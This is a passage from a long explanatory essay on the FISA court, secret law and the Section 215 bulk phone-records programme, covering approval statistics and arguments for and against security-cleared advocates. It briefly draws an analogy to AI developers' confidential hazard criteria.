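# Secret law, the FISA court and security-cleared advocates, and what they suggest for confidential AI hazard criteria

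## How the FISA court works and what counts as secret law

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, is a federal court in Washington that rules on US government requests to conduct foreign intelligence surveillance. Congress created it through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), along with a small appeal court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review. The FISA court's judges sit in private and in nearly every case hear only the government's lawyers. They mostly decide whether the evidence shows that a particular person is working for a foreign power. Occasionally, a judge must also decide what the surveillance statute itself means, and the ruling may be kept from the public. Critics call such rulings secret law.

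Before 1978 the executive branch tapped phones for national security without asking a judge, and it was unclear whether the Constitution allowed this. In the 1972 *Keith* case, the Supreme Court suggested that the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches) might require a warrant for national-security investigations, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and Court of Review, 1978-present*. But the justices expressly declined to rule on wiretaps for foreign intelligence, and some lower courts had approved them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Then a Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, found that officials had for years spied on Americans because of their politics, without any genuine security concern. FISA was a compromise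 of sorts that let the executive continue secret surveillance but required officials to get a judge's approval first for most surveillance inside the country.

### From the agency to the judge

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA court) has eleven judges, up from seven before the Patriot Act of 2001. The Chief Justice appoints them from among federal trial judges for terms of up to seven years, and they keep their normal caseload in their home courts. One of them is on duty in Washington each week. According to the court, staff withhold that judge's name from the government until the close of business on the Friday before, so that the government can't time an application to reach a judge it prefers.

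A request starts at an agency such as the FBI. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) lists what an officer must include in the application. The officer names or describes the target and swears to the facts indicating that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses a particular phone line, account or building. The officer also explains how the agency will limit what it gathers and keeps about Americans (minimization procedures), what kinds of communications it wants, and for how long. The Attorney General must approve the application before it goes to the court.

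Government lawyers normally submit a draft application at least a week before they want a ruling. A staff lawyer, whom the court calls a legal advisor, reviews it, talks to the government about anything that looks poorly supported, and writes the judge an analysis of its weak points. The judge can approve the application without a hearing, ask for more facts, call a hearing, add conditions, bring in an outside adviser, or refuse. At a hearing, the Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application appears with a witness from the agency. Once the government learns which way the judge is leaning, it may file a final version, revise the application first, or drop it.

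To approve surveillance, the judge must find probable cause, which is roughly a solid factual reason to believe something. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* section requires probable cause to believe both that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, each place or facility the agency wants to watch. If the target is a US person (a citizen or lawful permanent resident), the judge cannot base the finding solely on speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. The order lasts up to 90 days, or up to a year if the target is a foreign power or a foreigner working for one. In an emergency, the Attorney General can start surveillance at once but must tell a judge and file an application within seven days.

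All of this happens ex parte, meaning the judge hears only one side, because a target who knew of the request would change phones. The government's explainer *The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* notes that federal judges handle ordinary criminal wiretap requests the same way. In FISA cases, the material is also classified.

But hearing one side has a consequence for appeals. A judge who refuses an application must write down the reasons, and under the U.S. Code the government can take the refusal to the three judges of the Court of Review and from there to the Supreme Court. A judge who approves one has satisfied the only party in the room, so nobody is left to appeal. The Court of Review had no occasion to meet until 2002, twenty-four years after Congress created it. (FISA court judges can now send a question of law up to it on their own initiative.)

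Companies are the exception. When Yahoo refused in 2007 to comply with government surveillance directives, the FISA court took written arguments from both sides before ruling for the government in 2008, and the Court of Review upheld the ruling. Even then, the people whose data Yahoo had to hand over had no lawyer of their own in the case.

### One target or a whole programme

An individual order concerns a particular person. Under Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, judges instead reviewed an annual certification and did not rule on each proposed target. The targets had to be foreigners abroad, but the FISA court was involved because the agencies collected their communications from American phone and internet companies. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, submitted the certification. It covered the categories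 of intelligence they wanted and the procedures for choosing targets, handling Americans' communications and querying (searching) what the agencies had already collected. A judge checked whether the certification was consistent with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, then either approved it for up to a year or gave the government 30 days to correct the fault or stop.

*Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026), given to the Senate Judiciary Committee, describes four certifications: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and certain kinds of international drug activity. Goitein, who works at the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, is a critic of the programme, but her figure of 291,824 targets in 2024 comes from official statistics. By comparison, the court received 637 applications for individual surveillance and search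 orders for 2023–2024. Congress did not intend the eleven part-time judges to review each target individually, and they could not have reviewed that many.

Events in 2007 had already shown how much a judge's reading of FISA can affect surveillance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration had intercepted communications between people abroad and people in the United States without going to the FISA court. Journalists exposed this in 2005, and officials then asked the court for approval. In January 2007 the court approved the programme as a whole and let the government decide whether there was probable cause to link someone on the line to Al Qaeda or an allied group. When the order came up for renewal in May, the court required that a judge make that finding, so the government had to seek approval for each target. Congress had not amended FISA in between, and the new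 requirement came from the court's changed view of who must find probable cause. Officials complained of the workload and of an "intelligence gap". Congress responded with a stopgap law in August 2007 and then with Section 702.

Approving a certification nearly always requires interpreting the law. FISA's definition of foreign intelligence information, for instance, includes information that relates to the conduct of US foreign affairs, and someone has to decide how broadly to read such wording. Once a judge has accepted a procedure, analysts apply it to every target until the next yearly review, so the judge's role is closer to approving a regulation than to signing a search warrant.

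Still, the line between the two kinds of approval is blurry. The court says that most individual applications involve settled law and familiar technology, but a new surveillance technique can raise a new legal question in a single suspect's case. And the best-known secret interpretation was of Section 215, a provision on business records, not Section 702. The judges read Section 215 as letting the government collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, although existing court orders allow collection until 17 March 2027.

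### Three things a court can keep secret

People disagree about what a surveillance court may keep secret, though hardly anyone thinks it should publish everything. The debate is more productive when it separates the facts of a case, the method of surveillance and the meaning of the rule. The examples here are invented.

Suppose the FBI believes that Anna K., a clerk at a shipping firm in Baltimore, passes port schedules to a foreign navy, and a judge lets agents read her email. Her name, her employer and the evidence against her are facts of the case. Publishing them would end the investigation, but once it is over, much of the reason for keeping them secret is gone.

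Now suppose the agents can get Anna K.'s documents only because they have found a way to copy data from the printers her firm leases. The government will want to keep this method secret for as long as it works, because every other target with such a printer would unplug it if they found out.

Finally, a statute might let the government demand a shipping firm's records about its "customers", and a judge might decide in a sealed opinion that a customer is anyone who has ever received a parcel. Millions of people could look up the statute, but few of them would guess that it now covers them. Here, the meaning of the rule is secret. That meaning also outlasts the investigation, because the government can rely on the same interpretation later against somebody else.

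Secret law here means binding rules, or authoritative readings of public rules, that the people affected by them cannot read. Rudesill, a law professor who has examined the practice in all three branches of government for Just Security, an online forum on national-security law, similarly defines it as "legal authorities that require compliance that are classified or otherwise unpublished". He does not mean the term as an accusation. He distinguishes secret law from secret fact, which includes operations, plans, and intelligence sources and methods, so Anna K. and the printers would both count as secret fact.

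A judge's interpretation of a statute counts as law, even when the statute itself is public, because officials act on the statute as judges have construed it. When the FISA court approved the bulk collection of phone records, its interpretation "became part of the statute's meaning", as Goitein put it in an essay for the Brennan Center for Justice. Secret law can also come from the executive branch. Her other example is the set of standards that President Obama issued for using lethal force against suspected terrorists overseas, which agency officials had to follow.

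Donesa (2014), in *Is "Secret Law" Really Either?*, doubts that the label's two words are accurate, and both doubts have some merit. Congress receives copies of the court's significant opinions, and the Director of National Intelligence reviews them for release, which often follows some months later with passages blacked out. A legal interpretation that forty legislators have seen, and that the public will see next year, is not secret in the way that Anna K.'s name is. Goitein (2016), in *The New Era of Secret Law*, nonetheless counts any law that the government withholds from the public, whoever inside the government may have read it. That seems the better test if the concern is for people who want to know how the law applies to them, though it doesn't distinguish between law withheld for months and law withheld for years.

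A sealed order to a telephone company counts as "law" under Rudesill's wording, because the company and the officials have to comply with it. The doubt arises because the order doesn't require the company's customers to do anything, so the usual complaint about laws nobody can read, that people might break them by accident, doesn't apply to them. But the customers still have a stake, because the government takes their records and they might want to object, vote differently, or be more careful on the phone. A definition based on whom a rule affects, rather than on who must obey it, covers them.

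In practice, the three kinds of secret are mixed together. A FISA judge has to decide whether a foreign agent uses the "facilities" that the agency wants to watch. The judge might hold that all the mail servers in one city count as a single facility. That holding would be law, and everyone in the city would have an interest in it, but it would also tell a spy which servers to avoid. The government, which does the redacting, could black out the city and leave the principle, but whether the principle alone would reveal the method depends on the case.

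### Who could argue the other side

Even when the public cannot read an opinion, someone with a security clearance might be able to dispute the government's interpretation of the law before the judge adopts it. A party, such as Yahoo in 2007, has its own rights or duties at stake and can argue them. An amicus curiae (plural amici) is an outsider who advises a court without being a party, and the FISA court has had a pool of security-cleared amici since a 2015 statute. A special advocate, in British or Canadian closed proceedings, sees secret material and acts in the interests of the person the court has excluded. "Cleared advocate" is a convenient general term for anyone who gets access to secret material in order to argue against those who hold it.

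The same difficulty now arises outside the courts. Companies that develop AI systems must decide which knowledge is too dangerous to give out. Their hazard criteria are the lists, thresholds and instructions to automatic filters that they use to decide this. They cannot publish the criteria in full without helping the people the criteria are meant to stop. But if a filter refuses a biologist's harmless question, she cannot read the rule behind the refusal and has no way to argue that it is a bad one. Could a security-cleared advocate make that argument for her?

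## The case that the law must be published

Some critics of the FISA court think that adding a security-cleared advocate does far too little, because the rule stays secret and only one more person can read it. They accept that the government may hide whom it is watching, and often how, but they think it must publish the rules it acts under, including judges' interpretations of them. Their main example is the telephone-records programme that judges approved under Section 215.

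### Why a hidden rule might not be law

Philosophers who agree on little else tend to agree that the law must be published. As Goitein points out, even Thomas Hobbes, who wanted a sovereign with absolute power, insisted that the sovereign publish the laws and the reasons for them. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller developed the idea in *The Morality of Law* (1964), partly through a fable about a king named Rex who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. In one attempt, Rex writes a legal code, keeps it as a state secret and uses it to decide disputes. His subjects complain that they cannot know the rules he is judging them by. Fuller concluded that a ruler who completely fails to make the rules known has made no law at all.

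Few people read statutes, but Fuller argued that publishing them is justified even if only one person in a hundred does, because people can then criticise the law and tell whether officials are obeying it. Both reasons apply even when the reader is not bound by the law, so they also support publishing surveillance law, which mostly binds officials.

Fuller also required officials to follow the rules they had announced, and Section 215 fits Rex's failure to do this better than it fits his secret code. Congress had published Section 215, but a reader would have got a false idea of what the government could collect. That is arguably worse than a rule people know is secret, since they at least know to ask about it. But Fuller kept his harshest verdict for total failure. Almost all American law is public, so on his theory a few dozen sealed opinions are a defect in what is still a legal system.

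Immanuel Kant's test is less strict. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its guiding principle is incompatible with publicity. The result depends heavily on how the principle is worded. A plan to read a particular clerk's email tonight fails, because announcing it would defeat it, but a rule that judges may approve secret surveillance of suspected foreign agents passes, and Congress announced such a rule in 1978. The law professor Heidi Kitrosser, whom Goitein follows here, finds the same division in the US Constitution, which she reads as sometimes letting officials carry out a law in secret but requiring the law itself to be public. The Supreme Court has not gone that far. In 1980 it recognised a public right to attend criminal trials, and lower courts have disagreed about whether any such right extends beyond the courtroom.

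### Contesting, correcting and catching mistakes

The practical objections to secret law are easier to assess separately, because they don't all call for publication.

People who cannot read a rule cannot contest it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, in February 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who had sued could not show that the government was collecting their communications. Ordinarily that is a problem of secret facts, since a person cannot tell from a published rule about foreign agents whether she is a suspect. But anyone who learns of a rule that lets the government take everybody's records also learns that it covers her.

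Legislators cannot fix an interpretation they don't know about, and voters cannot press them to. Members of the intelligence committees usually do know about it, but they seldom act. Goitein cites Jack Goldsmith, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under President George W. Bush, to explain why. A committee that wins a secret fight with the executive gets no credit from voters, and it may get the blame if an attack follows.

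Mistakes in secret law are also harder to catch. In the ordinary federal system, Goitein counts about 670 trial judges in 94 districts and thirteen appeals courts, all able to read and criticise one another's opinions. The FISA court has eleven judges and usually hears from only one party. In her other example, from the executive branch, Goldsmith took over his office in 2003, found its secret memos on torture "sloppily reasoned" and withdrew them. Goitein treats this as an unusual act of courage, and it probably was, but it also suggests that a new reader on the inside can sometimes catch a bad opinion.

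Circulating an opinion to every member of Congress would partly meet the legislators' complaint, and a capable opposing advocate with a security clearance might catch errors. But only publication lets the public object to the rule, sue over it or vote on it. Goitein similarly thinks that proposals to share secret law more widely within government might improve the legal reasoning but would still leave the public unable to hold officials to account.

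### How "relevant" came to cover everyone's phone records

In 1998 Congress let the FBI ask the FISA court for the records of a few kinds of business, such as car-rental firms and storage companies. The FBI needed specific facts suggesting that the person the records were about was a foreign power's agent. Section 215 of the Patriot Act removed both limits in 2001, letting the FBI seek "any tangible things" as long as they were for an authorised investigation. In March 2006 Congress added an apparent safeguard by requiring the application to show reasonable grounds to believe that the things were "relevant to an authorized investigation".

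The National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk since late 2001, on the president's authority alone. The records listed which number called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Two months after the amendment, government lawyers asked the FISA court to approve the collection under Section 215.

They argued, roughly, that because terrorists use telephones, the phone companies' data must include records of their calls. Investigators cannot know in advance which records will matter, because they may identify a suspect's number only later and then want to see whom he called years ago. The NSA's method of tracing contacts works only if it can search the full set of records. They concluded that the full set is relevant, even though almost every record in it has nothing to do with terrorism.

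The lawyers had some support for this, because judges in civil lawsuits and grand jury investigations let people demand large batches of documents, only a few of which turn out to be useful. But those batches normally concern a particular company, person or period, whereas the NSA wanted the records of nearly every American, daily, with no end date.

The court restricted what analysts could do with the records. They had to start from a number they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, and they could follow its contacts three steps out. Even so, if every phone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, three steps from a single suspect's number would take in 100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 numbers, or just over a million.

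Judge Malcolm Howard approved the collection on 24 May 2006. His order set conditions for handling the records but did not explain why all of them were relevant. Each order ran for about ninety days, and over the next seven years fifteen judges renewed the programme thirty-five times. One of them, Judge Reggie Walton, wrote an opinion in December 2008, but it addressed only whether a separate privacy statute barred the collection. No judge set out the full case for the court's interpretation of "relevant" until August 2013.

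Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and again in 2011. During the May 2011 debate, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon warned colleagues that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how their government had interpreted the Patriot Act. Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew about the interpretation, but he could not lawfully describe it. He told the Senate that it was almost as if there were two Patriot Acts, and that "many members of Congress have not read the one that matters".

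Rumold's *The Freedom of Information Act and the Fight Against Secret (Surveillance) Law* discusses four traditional ways to expose secret law: congressional investigation, discovery in a lawsuit, leaks and requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The *New York Times* made a request under the Act about Section 215, but a judge ruled against it in 2012. Disclosure eventually came through a leak. On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a FISA court order, supplied by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that required Verizon's business arm to hand over all its customers' call records.

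Judge Claire Eagan wrote the missing opinion that August, and the court released it in September. She reasoned that the records were relevant in bulk because the NSA needed them in bulk to find unknown terrorists' connections. She also noted that no company had ever challenged such an order. According to Goitein, critics said the opinion lacked rigour and left out contrary case law.

### What the later courts decided

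The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, sued within a week of the leak. It could use the leaked order to show that the surveillance covered it, which the plaintiffs in *Amnesty* had been unable to show. It lost at first. In December 2013 Judge William Pauley, a trial judge in New York, held that the statute did not allow such a suit, and added that the claim would have failed anyway because the government was right about relevance.

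The federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, reversed him on 7 May 2015 in *ACLU v. Clapper*. It held that the ACLU could sue and that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The judges read the statute's phrase "relevant to an authorized investigation" to mean a particular investigation. The government had cited only its counterterrorism work in general and the chance that the records would be useful one day. The court called this broad reading of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted".

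The government argued, as a fallback, that Congress had adopted the FISA court's interpretation by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. Donesa, who disputes that Section 215 rested on secret law at all, likewise relies on congressional intent and the legislative process. The Second Circuit rejected the government's argument because many members of Congress and the entire public had not known of the interpretation. In 2011, for instance, the House intelligence committee had not passed the government's classified summary on to other members. The judges had already rejected the interpretation based on the statute's wording, so what Congress knew mattered only to whether the renewals had adopted it anyway. A correspondent quoted in Lawfare's *A Reader's Two Questions About the 215 Opinion* gave this point too much weight in thinking that the whole ruling seemed to depend on who in Congress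 had known.

The Second Circuit did not decide whether bulk collection violated the Fourth Amendment. It also declined to order the NSA to stop, because Section 215 was due to expire within weeks and Congress was debating it. Congress let the provision lapse for two days in June and then passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk programme after a six-month transition. Judge Michael Mosman of the FISA court allowed collection to continue during the transition. He wrote that he disagreed with the Second Circuit, whose rulings did not bind him.

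In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, and three other Somali immigrants appealed their convictions for sending money to the militant group al-Shabaab. After the Snowden leak, officials had cited the case as a success for the phone-records programme. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with the Second Circuit that the collection had violated the statute. It said the programme may well have violated the Fourth Amendment too, but it did not have to decide that question, and it upheld the convictions because the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. The judges had read the classified file, and they remarked that officials' public statements about the programme's part in the case did not match it.

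Two appeals courts have rejected the interpretation based on the statute's wording. Neither held that the government must publish its judges' interpretations of the law. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

### Did secrecy cause the error or prolong it?

The history of Section 215 is good evidence that secrecy delays correction. The secret interpretation of the statute lasted seven years. Within two years of its becoming public, an appeals court rejected it and Congress legislated against it.

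The evidence that secrecy caused the error is weaker. Wyden, in a statement that the Brennan Center published with Goitein's report, called secret law "the root cause" of most of the biggest recent intelligence scandals. But Judge Pauley heard the ACLU's lawyers argue the other side in open court and still thought the government was right. Judge Mosman had read the Second Circuit's published reasoning and was not persuaded. If the error had depended on secrecy, one would expect publicity to have changed more judges' minds. But by 2013 the FISA court had seven years of its own renewals to defend. A judge considering the question for the first time in 2006 might have been more careful if she had expected the public to read her opinion. Writing out the reasons might have been enough to expose the difficulty. Some of the damage may also have come from hearing only one side, which a judge can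 do even when she plans to publish her opinion.

The wording of the statute may also deserve some blame. Just Security's *Secret Law, Targeting, and the Problem of Standards*, a response to Rudesill's work on secret law, draws attention to loose legal standards, and "relevant" is one. The 1998 provision had required specific facts about a particular person. It is hard to see how any judge, in secret or otherwise, could have stretched that requirement to cover the whole country.

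Goitein's better causal argument is that officials will rely on a legal theory more boldly if they expect nobody to see it. If the government had known in 2006 that the ruling would be public, it might have gone to Congress instead of asking the court for the order, as it did in 2007 when the court narrowed its approval of the wiretapping programme. McNeal (2015) draws a comparison with Section 702, whose scope Congress had debated publicly and observers understood. Section 702 lets the government collect the contents of communications, which is more intrusive than collecting lists of calls, and Congress kept it in force for eighteen years. Openness lets voters and legislators decide on surveillance, though it does not reliably reduce it.

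### Interpretations that would give away a method

The government's main reply is that some interpretations cannot be published safely. For years it refused to release even the general rules for bulk phone collection, arguing that terrorists who knew of the programme would change their habits.

Goitein thinks this argument would also justify keeping wiretap laws secret. Congress published the rules for criminal wiretaps in 1968 and for foreign intelligence wiretaps in 1978, and nobody claims it should have hidden them from criminals and spies. She also notes that exposure did not end the programmes. After journalists revealed the Bush administration's warrantless wiretapping, officials asked Congress to continue it under public law and kept praising its results.

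That is a fair point against officials who had claimed that publicity would be fatal, but it doesn't show that publicity did no harm. A programme can lose some of its targets and still be worth running. The phone-records programme is also a poor test, because it may have had little value to lose. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, reported in 2014 that it had found no threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

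Goitein's remedy for individual opinions is mostly to draft them differently. A judge who knows that the public will read an opinion can keep the legal reasoning separate from the names and places, as the FISA court began to do with some opinions after 2013. If the two can't be separated, the government could publish a vague summary immediately and the full text when the operation ends. This would work well for a single investigation, but less well for a method that agencies expect to use for decades, because there is no clear end point at which to publish the full text.

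Officials wanted to use Section 702 to compel help from a type of company that the existing definition did not cover, and they regarded the type itself as classified. Congress could not name it in a public statute, so in 2024 it amended Section 702 with a definition broad enough to hide it. Goitein (2026) complained to the Senate that the new definition covered "a dizzying range of U.S. companies". If the government's fear was justified, publishing the precise rule would have shown adversaries which firms to avoid. But hiding it gave the government more power on paper than it had asked for, and left thousands of businesses unsure whether the law applied to them.

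### Rudesill's rules for law that stays secret

Rudesill, who has worked in all three branches of government, including the intelligence agencies, accepts that some secret law will continue and wants to govern it. In Just Security's *Congress Must Heed Koh's Call to Surface Secret Law*, he gives the defenders their due. Secret law can reflect a sincere wish to bring legal limits to covert work, and lawyers may give franker advice in confidence. The alternative to a secret legal opinion may be a secret operation with no legal opinion behind it. (Goitein doubts this, because officials want the protection that a legal opinion gives them.)

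He proposes a set of rules for every branch:

- Secret law must give way to the public's understanding of published law.
- There can be no secret crimes.
- The government must announce that a new piece of secret law exists, without revealing its sensitive content, so that citizens can ask their representatives to look into it.
- Each piece of secret law expires after a short time unless officials actively renew it. A brief for the Scholars Strategy Network (2016) suggests about four years.
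- Several stages of review take place within each branch, and Congress sees everything.
- A corps of non-partisan lawyers in all three branches has clearance to read all of it.

Goitein is closer to this than her rhetoric suggests. She considers banning secret law outright, but for now she recommends strict limits and keeps a ban as a fallback. A law could be kept secret only if an inter-agency panel found that publishing it was highly likely to lead to death, serious injury or major economic or property damage, and then for no more than twelve years. She would never allow secrecy for pure legal analysis or for an interpretation that stretches a statute's words.

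Section 215 is a useful test of Rudesill's rules, some of which would have helped more than others. The announcement rule would probably have helped most. A public notice in 2006 that the FISA court had adopted a significant new interpretation of Section 215 would have alerted legislators and the press seven years before Snowden did, while revealing very little to an adversary. The expiry rule would have done less. The court's orders already expired about every ninety days, and judges repeatedly renewed them. The statute also had expiry dates, and Congress renewed it twice. Goitein cites the law professor Emily Berman's finding that such deadlines in national security law rarely prompt real reconsideration.

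Requiring judges to defer to public understanding might not have stopped the programme, because the FISA judges thought they had found the public meaning of "relevant", with the help of subpoena precedents that the government's lawyers had supplied. Goitein makes this criticism herself, and would instead forbid any secret interpretation that lacks support in published case law or runs against most of it. That test is firmer, but a judge who hears only the government would still rely largely on its lawyers to report what the case law is. Rudesill's corps of cleared lawyers could check their account, but he describes them as non-partisan readers, and his outline does not assign any of them to argue for the telephone customer.

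## The case that a closed court can test the government by itself

Some judges who had run the FISA court told Congress that it didn't need a permanent advocate to oppose the government, because the court already did most of the testing of the government's case itself. Walton (2013), then its presiding judge, explained in two letters to the Senate how the court handled applications. John Bates (2014), a former presiding judge who by then ran the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, sent Congress the fuller argument in comments "on behalf of the Judiciary".

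Bates probably spoke for fewer judges than that phrase implies. He had consulted the presiding judges of both FISA courts and some of their colleagues, but the Judicial Conference, which normally gives the federal judges' view on legislation, had not considered the matter. Emptywheel's *James Clapper Bates Stamp and Gutting the FISA Advocate* (2014) reports that after Bates wrote again in August 2014, the law professor Steve Vladeck objected that at least two former FISA judges had endorsed reform. Bates's arguments could still be sound even if few judges shared them.

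### The comparison with ordinary warrants

Ordinary criminal warrants and wiretap orders are also ex parte, meaning the judge hears only from the government. Bates wrote that federal trial judges receive dozens of these requests a day, and that most FISA applications call for the same kind of decision about one target. Adding an advocate at this stage would give suspected spies and terrorists more protection than ordinary citizens get in a criminal investigation.

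The comparison is weaker once the search is over. A criminal defendant can ask the trial judge to exclude evidence that came from a bad warrant, and the defence lawyer can usually read the sworn statement behind it. FISA also lets defendants challenge the evidence, but few get the chance. According to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the government gave notice that it meant to use FISA evidence in four criminal proceedings in 2023, two in 2024 and six in 2025. None of these proceedings involved Section 702. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported that electronic surveillance orders targeted between 500 and 999 people in 2025. Even a defendant who gets notice rarely sees the application, because the Attorney General can have the judge review it in private.

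Many ordinary warrants also go unchallenged, for instance because the police find nothing or the suspect pleads guilty. But an officer writing a sworn statement for a warrant can't tell in advance whether a defence lawyer will read it, so the officer has a reason to be careful every time. An FBI agent preparing a FISA application has much less reason to expect a hostile reader.

Companies can object, as Yahoo did, but they rarely do. The court granted about 750 applications for business records from 2005 through 2012, and Walton reported in July 2013 that no recipient of an order had used the statute's procedure to challenge it.

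The comparison also leaves out the cases that started the argument. Bates pointed out that bulk phone collection and Section 702 took up only a small share of the court's cases and time, but a single phone-records order affected far more people than all the individual orders combined. Bates quoted a review group appointed by President Obama, which likened most FISA cases to ordinary warrant requests. In the same passage, the group said that the court sometimes faces novel and complex legal questions, which "would benefit from an adversary proceeding".

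### Lawyers who work for the judge

The court's legal staff do much of the questioning that an opponent would otherwise do. According to Walton, they talk to government lawyers every day by secure telephone about the facts and law in pending applications. They also hold meetings, from one or two a month to two or three a week, often about a new technology or search technique. The court keeps the staff's written analyses and the judge's notes, so a judge considering a renewal can see what worried the previous judge. For Section 702, the government usually sent a draft submission about a month before the final version, and several staff lawyers reviewed it.

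Congress has since put part of this practice into law. Under *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, as amended in 2024, one or more designated attorneys must review every application for electronic surveillance of a US person. They must report any weaknesses in writing and recommend that the judge approve, deny or modify the application.

But a staff lawyer's job is to give the judge a fair assessment, which is sometimes that the application is fine. Nobody on the staff has the job of making the best case against the government. This probably matters most when the government's position looks reasonable at first.

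Walton wrote that applications for the phone-records programme went through a "more exacting" process than others, with more staff time on each, partly because the court required detailed information about how the government was using its authority. Yet in seven years of renewals no judge wrote out the full argument for the court's reading of "relevant". The scrutiny seems to have focused much more on whether the NSA was following the court's conditions than on whether the statute allowed the collection, the question an advocate for the telephone customers would have raised first.

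### Why approval rates mislead

Critics have called the court a rubber stamp because it approves more than 99% of applications. Walton replied that this figure covers only final applications, so it leaves out the drafts that the government changes or drops after hearing the judge's view. He added that criminal wiretaps have an even higher approval rate. From 2008 through 2012, judges authorised all but five of 13,593 wiretap requests.

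Walton's court then began counting the changes it prompted. From July through September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters before it, either to the information the government provided or to the powers it received. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, cited the figure in a press release, *FISA Court* (2013), as proof that the court was not a rubber stamp. Walton was more cautious because most of the exchanges were informal, so it could be a matter of judgement whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

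Since 2015 the law has required the courts to publish yearly figures, which take drafts into account. The Justice Department counts only final applications. To see the difference, suppose the FBI sends the court a draft asking for ninety days' access to the email and office phone of Anna K., the invented shipping clerk.

| What happens to the draft | Courts' count | Justice Department's count |
|---|---|---|
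| The judge wants more evidence, the FBI adds it, and the judge signs the order as proposed | Granted | Approved |
| The judge will allow only sixty days, and the government changes the order before filing the final version | Modified | Approved |
| The judge accepts the email but not the phone, and the government leaves the phone out of the final version | Denied in part | Approved |
| The judge is going to refuse, and the government files no final version | Denied | Not counted |
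| The government drops the draft for reasons of its own | Not counted | Not counted |

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported 352 applications for 2024. Judges granted 267 orders without substantive changes, modified 72, denied 15 in part and denied none in full. One application was still pending at the end of the year. Three of the modified orders concerned Section 702 certifications, which the total of 352 excludes. Without those three, judges modified or partly denied 84 of the 351 applications they decided, or about 24%.

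That is hard to reconcile with a rubber stamp. But the absence of full denials in 2024 is significant, because this count also treats a draft that the government abandons after a warning from the court as a denial. Walton had described such cases, in which the government held back an application after learning that a judge would not approve it, and there were none in 2024.

The gap between the two counts was much wider in 2025. The Justice Department counted 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches and reported that judges had modified eight. The Administrative Office counted 257 drafts, of which judges granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three outright. So judges intervened in about 3% of cases by the department's count and 39% by the Administrative Office's. The department said it included the courts' figures in its letter to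 Congress because they reflect the "robust interaction" between the government and the court.

The courts' figures are the better guide to how much the judges do, but they are rough. A case counts as modified whether the judge shortens the surveillance or only requires an extra report. The figures also miss some of the court's work, because if a judge's questions lead the FBI to produce better evidence, the case counts as granted without modification.

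The statistics also can't measure whether the court has interpreted the law correctly. If a judge had tightened the NSA's rules for handling phone records while renewing the order to collect them, the case would have been counted as "modified", even though the NSA would still have received nearly everyone's records.

### Candour in front of an opponent

Bates worried most that an advocate might reduce the information reaching the judge. Government lawyers who appear ex parte owe the judge a heightened duty of candour, which means volunteering facts that hurt their own case, and Bates wrote that they routinely did so. He feared that agencies would volunteer less if the same information also went to "a permanent bureaucratic adversary", and that they might abandon a valuable operation rather than reveal a sensitive method to one more person. The judge would then know less, and the advocate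 could not make up the loss because they had no power to investigate independently.

Bates's own experience gave him some reason to trust the existing arrangement. In 2011 the government disclosed that the NSA's Section 702 collection was picking up more purely domestic communications than the court had understood. Bates ruled, with no opposing lawyer in the case, that the procedures for handling some of this material violated the Fourth Amendment. But by then the court had approved the collection for about three years on a mistaken understanding of it. The critical blog post *Former Presiding Judge, John Bates, Makes Compelling Case to Eliminate FISA Court* adds that Bates asked the NSA that August how many purely domestic communications it was collecting, and did not insist when it failed to give him a number.

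Bates's prediction that officials would tell a judge less if an opponent were listening is plausible, since intelligence agencies limit who sees their sources even within the government. But it also weakens his side's argument, which requires officials to be more candid than that. When Congress created the amici in 2015, it tried to address Bates's concern by letting the court keep communicating with the government alone, under the same heightened duties. This addresses the legal obligation, but an agency may still be reluctant to share information.

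A more basic problem is that a judge can't easily notice what an application leaves out, as the FBI's omissions in its applications to surveil Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, later showed. The government has responded mostly by having insiders check more. In 2020 the Justice Department began "completeness" reviews, which check the underlying facts of a case for omissions. It reviewed 95 applications between May 2020 and March 2021, according to the *Chairman's White Paper*, which also warns that the specialised lawyers who do this work have little time for it. Since 2024, according to ODNI, every application has had to include a certification that it is accurate and complete, and any potentially exculpatory information the applicant knows of. Officials who intentionally mislead the court face suspension or dismissal.

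These measures fit Bates's view well because they strengthen candour without adding an opponent. But they leave most of the checking to people who work for the applicant.

### Delay, and disputes about facts

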